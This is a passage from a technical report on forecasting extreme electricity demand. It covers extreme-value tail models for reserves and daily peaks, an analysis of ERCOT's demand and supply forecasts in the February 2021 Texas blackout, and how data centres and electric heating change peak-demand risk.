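Most of the saving over past forecast errors, which treat every day as equally uncertain, comes from having any forecast of the day's uncertainty. Letting the GPD vary adds little until the most extreme levels. It asks for less reserve in 60% to 74% of half-hours and more in the rest, when a constant tail would leave the operator with more risk than intended. (The paper labels these rows "downward" reserve. The labels appear to be swapped, since a shortage arises when net load is higher than forecast. At the low quantiles, the saving over a constant GPD reached 24.6%.)

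The test year had 17,520 half-hours, so each region should have had fewer than two outcomes above its 0.9999 quantile. The data therefore strongly support the calibration result at the 0.99 quantile, but at 0.9999 it depends mostly on the GPD assumption. A national operator can't add up regional quantiles to get a national quantile, because the regions won't all have their worst half-hour at the same time. Browell and Fasiolo leave the dependence between regions to future work.

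### Forecasting a day's peak directly

Yu and Tang forecast the day's maximum directly. Their method uses decision trees to group past days with similar conditions, fits a GEV distribution to the peaks in each group and averages over many trees. The forecaster can account for dependence between hours by adding to the predictors either recent demand or an existing point forecast whose errors are roughly independent.

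On 1,000 simulated peaks, the method had a CRPS of 0.677, against 0.719 for an additive GEV model. Its estimate of the 0.999 quantile was also much closer to the true value than a quantile forest's. But the simulated peaks came from a GEV distribution, which gave the method an advantage. A real daily peak is the maximum of only 24 closely related hourly values, so the limit theorem behind the GEV justifies its use less well for daily peaks than for annual ones.

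In a case study of PJM, a large US grid operator, Yu and Tang report that their method committed 38% less capacity over a year than the industry's approach at the same level of risk. The industry's approach is designed for annual peaks, so much of the gain probably comes from using the day's conditions at all, and a simpler model that also uses them might achieve a good part of it. Related work, such as *Extreme value distributions of peak loads for non-residential customer segments* (2025), applies extreme value distributions to smaller parts of the grid.

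### Texas in February 2021

Early on 15 February 2021, power stations across Texas failed in extreme cold. ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, began disconnecting customers to prevent a total collapse. The cuts lasted nearly three days and reached 20 GW. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and at least 210 died, most from causes connected to the outages.

FERC and NERC compare ERCOT's forecasts for that winter with what happened.

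| ERCOT winter demand | GW |
|---|---|
| 50/50 forecast | 57.7 |
| Previous record, January 2018 | 65.8 |
| 90/10 forecast | 67.2 |
| Highest demand served, 14 February | 69.9 |
| Estimated peak without cuts, 15 February | 76.8 |

Estimated demand was 14% above the 90/10 forecast. Demand should exceed that forecast in one winter out of ten, so exceeding it once doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong. The two published quantiles are not enough to determine how surprising the margin was, because that depends on the distribution fitted to them. A peak of 76.8 GW has a return period of about 200 winters under a normal distribution with those quantiles, and 64 under a Gumbel distribution.

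A stronger reason to doubt the forecast is that the historical sample contained many mild winters and few cold ones, as FERC and NERC point out. Mild winters provide almost no information about how steeply demand climbs in severe cold, when many southern homes switch on resistive electric heating. The neighbouring operators' 90/10 forecasts had even less basis. SPP added 5% to its 50/50 forecast, and MISO's winter forecast used a margin derived from summer peaks.

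The larger error was in supply, and even a perfect demand forecast would not have prevented the blackouts. ERCOT's extreme scenario allowed for 14 GW of outages, which ERCOT took to be the 95th percentile. For more than two days, an average of 34 GW was unavailable. The two figures aren't counted in exactly the same way, but subtracting 34 GW from the 82.5 GW of supply that ERCOT had projected leaves about 48.5 GW, less than even the 50/50 demand forecast.

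Cold caused both the high demand and the failures. Across Texas and the neighbouring regions, freezing accounted for 44% of the outages and reductions in output, and fuel problems, mostly with natural gas, for another 31%. Texas gas production fell 70% from its January average as wells froze and gas facilities lost power. The power cuts made the gas shortage worse, although 60% of the gas-fired units with fuel supply problems had those problems only before the cuts began.

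If the chances of extreme demand and extreme outages were 10% and 5% per winter, both would occur in one winter in 200 if they were independent. If extreme outages happened only in winters with extreme demand, both would occur in one winter in 20. ERCOT considered the two together and found that 1.4 GW of reserves would remain. It considered low wind separately, as a loss of 5.3 GW. No scenario combined all three. One that did would have shown a deficit of 3.9 GW, and would still have been far too mild, because the outage figure came from ordinary winters.

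The *reserve margin*, the usual summary measure, was even more misleading. NERC's assessment before the winter put ERCOT's at 50%, meaning that expected capacity exceeded expected peak demand by half. NERC used the 50/50 forecast and assumed that gas-fired stations without guaranteed fuel could run at full output.

### Changes in planning

FERC and NERC recommended that planners in southern states base winter forecasts on peaks from severe cold spells and allow for the steep rise in heating demand. They also asked planners to reconsider how much gas and wind capacity to count on, and to examine scenarios beyond the 90/10 case, such as low wind with freezing rain. Using only cold winters gives a better estimate of demand in such a winter, but planners must then multiply the probability of a given peak in a cold winter by the chance of having one. Otherwise they would overstate the risk, much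 as they would by oversampling extremes.

Henry reports in *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* that NERC's national assessments now use probabilistic measures with defined thresholds alongside reserve margins. New reliability standards also require generator owners to prepare for cold weather. Even with these changes, the US grid ran "very close to the edge" during its latest test, Winter Storm Fern, according to Patel (2026) in *Five Winters After Uri*.

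### Data centres and electric heating

Past peaks are a poor guide to demand from equipment that isn't installed yet. In its 2025 long-term assessment, NERC projected that summer peak demand would grow by 224 GW over ten years, up from 132 GW in the previous year's assessment. POWER Magazine reports that the winter projection rose from 149 to 245 GW. Utility Dive puts the new summer figure at 24% of the 2025 peak and attributes most of the growth to data centres. The one-year revision to the summer projection is therefore about 10% of current peak demand, a large error for planners to handle in addition to uncertainty about the weather.

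A data centre that runs steadily shifts the whole distribution of demand. In the winter example, an extra 1 GW at all hours would raise the expected number of evenings above 50 GW from 0.2 to 0.57 per winter. If planners thought additions of 0 GW and 2 GW were equally likely, the average addition would still be 1 GW, but the expected number would be 0.84. Using only the central projection therefore understates the risk, so the predictive distribution should include uncertainty about construction.

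Electric heating adds most demand on the coldest evenings, so it stretches the tail as well as shifting it. If it raised the standard deviation from 3 to 3.3 GW and left the mean unchanged, demand would exceed 50 GW more than twice as often. The Spokesman-Review reports that electrified heating is one reason winter peaks are growing faster than summer ones. Planners can run past weather through a model of the homes and equipment they expect, but they need evidence from places that already heat with electricity to support the model's response to severe cold.

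The official supply projections are disputed too. Robb (2026), NERC's chief executive, testified that 13 of 23 areas face challenges securing enough capacity over the next decade. In *A preliminary review of seasonal capacity supply*, Grid Strategies responds that NERC assumed less new generation than other forecasts do, and that some regions would get a different risk rating if other data were used.

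NERC expects demand to rise in 21 of 23 regions in the winter of 2026–27 but says the supply outlook has improved (Skinner, 2026, *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*). FERC also finds more generation than last year, but a smaller margin for error in extreme cold (The Times Leader, 2026, *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold*). NERC warns that transmission and gas pipeline limits could cause shortfalls in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*). Grid operators can seek emergency authority to make data centres switch to their backup generators (Skinner, 2026). A peak forecast would then have to include the chance that the operator uses this authority and that the generators start in the cold.
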